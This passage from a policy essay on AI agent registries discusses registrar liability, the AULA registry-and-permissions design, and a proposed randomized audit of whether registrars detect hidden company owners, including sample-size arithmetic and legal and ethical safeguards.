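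If a registrar had to pay even when it had done its checks, it might turn away anyone who looked unusual, as some incorporation services did when a customer seemed linked to terrorism. New firms and foreigners would suffer most. A fairer rule would make the registrar pay only if it had skipped a required check or ignored a clear warning. The registrar must also have enough capital or insurance to pay.

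Court supervision is another possibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry records each agent and the person or company responsible for it. Software would check each action against the agent's legal permissions before the agent could carry it out. A sub-agent could never have more authority than the agent that created it, and revoking an agent's authority would also revoke the authority of all its sub-agents.

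The registrar would owe a court or regulator duties of independence, confidentiality and record integrity, which its customers could not waive by contract. These duties would stop the registrar from altering an entry for a favoured client, but they don't require it to find out who controls a company. AULA accepts a company as the responsible party, so a judge who ordered the registrar to reveal the name it holds could still receive the name of a nominee.

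AULA's public record doesn't show names, so outsiders can look up an agent but can't search for everything one person owns. This protects privacy, but it also means that only the registrar can notice a nominee with fifty companies. Evidence is also limited so far, as the results of a simulation comparing AULA with existing controls are still to come. Two companies have filed provisional patent applications on the design.

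If registries compete for customers, the laxest may attract the most. AULA proposes that each country register the agents of people and companies based there. This works for people, who cannot easily move, but an operator could choose a registry by forming a company in its country. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. Such pressure seems to have worked on tax havens. But FATF's grades showed that written rules are a poor guide to behaviour, so it would be better to test what each registry does.

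### Designing an audit of registries

The shell-company experiments provide a good model. Auditors would apply for agent identities with several customer profiles, each of which differs from the control in only one way:

| Profile | What the applicant tells the registrar | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A small software firm, owned by its director, wants to register one agent | The ordinary check |
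| Nominee | The director signs for an owner who prefers to stay private | Whether the registrar asks who the owner is |
| Bulk | The same director wants agents for ten companies | Whether anybody counts |
| Sale | The firm has a new owner and wants to keep its agent's registration | Whether a sale leads to a new check |
| No supervisor | The agent will run the company without human approval | Whether the registrar asks who will answer for it |

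Changing one thing at a time would avoid the flaw in the original email about FATF's rules, which changed two.

The auditors would group firms by type and country, then let a computer choose a profile at random for each firm within a group. They would leave at least three months before approaching the same firm again. Two people who had not seen the original application would sort each response into one of six outcomes:

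1. The registrar asks who ultimately owns or controls the company and verifies the answer.
2. It asks but accepts whatever the applicant writes.
3. It verifies only the company or the person who signs.
4. It verifies only a key or domain, or nothing.
5. It refuses.
6. It doesn't reply.

The auditors would also need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The original researchers could use FATF's standard for customer checks, but agent registries have no such standard, so a registrar that never asks about owners may be following its own rules. The audit should therefore report both how often registrars break their published rules and, more important to a merchant, how often somebody could get an identity while hiding the owner.

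Unlike the original team, the auditors could complete a sample of registrations, confirm that the credentials worked and then cancel them. Testing open blockchain registries would be of little use, since they are already known to accept anyone.

### How many approaches would it take?

Suppose that 10% of approaches with the control profile end in a failure, and the auditors want to be able to detect a rate of 20% for the nominee profile. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of approaches needed in each group is about:

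n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two standards, and the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Testing all five profiles would take 980 approaches. Comparing four profiles with the control creates four chances of a false alarm, and a strict correction for that raises the total to about 1,400. Smaller differences require much larger groups, with about 680 approaches in each to tell 10% from 15%.

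These numbers are manageable for incorporation services because the original study found more than 3,700 of them. But there may be only a few dozen agent registries, and many use automated forms. A form that accepts an application once will probably accept it a hundred times, so repeat attempts add almost no information.

With so few registries, the auditors could test every one with every profile, in random order, and publish what each registry did, so they would not need to estimate an average from a sample. They could still compare how the registries treat two profiles. If six registries treat the nominee profile differently from the control, and all six are laxer with it, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

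The larger experiment would suit the firms around the registries, because they deal with applicants directly and there are enough of them to compare groups. These firms include the domain sellers through which people can register agents, the enablers that submit customers to payment networks, the accredited issuers of company credentials, and incorporation services that offer a company with an agent already attached. Repeating the audit each year would show whether a new rule had changed anything, as the second round of shell-company emails did.

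### Keeping the audit legal

An agent audit should use real companies, as the original team did when it tested banks. GLEIF's video check would expose an invented person, and a forged passport would be illegal in most places.

The auditors could form real companies with one researcher as director and another as the real owner, under a genuine agreement between the two. They would declare the owner where the law requires it, as it does in Britain. They could then test whether the agent registrar asks who the owner is or looks it up. No document would need to be false, though some applicants would still have to keep quiet about the purpose of the test.

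That remaining deception needs a justification. An email takes a few minutes to answer, but a video call with two members of staff takes much longer, so the auditors should complete only as many calls as they need. They should get an ethics board's approval, have lawyers check the plan in each country, and tell a regulator beforehand. The registered agents should never trade with anybody. Registrars that fail should get time to fix the problem before the auditors publish their names, since abusers could use a list of the laxest registrars to choose one.

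### Has anyone tried it?

No published audit of this kind seems to exist. The closest are tests by Ian Carroll and James Burton, who obtained web certificates for real companies with misleading names. Each test showed that a check could fail, but neither had a control group or enough applications to estimate how often. The studies of ERC-8004 counted existing registrations, and none involved applying to a registrar. AULA's simulation will compare the behaviour of software agents, so it cannot show how staff respond when a director mentions an owner who wants to stay anonymous.

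Nobody knows how many registrars someone would have to approach before one agreed to register an AI agent with a hidden owner. The equivalent number for shell companies was about ten.
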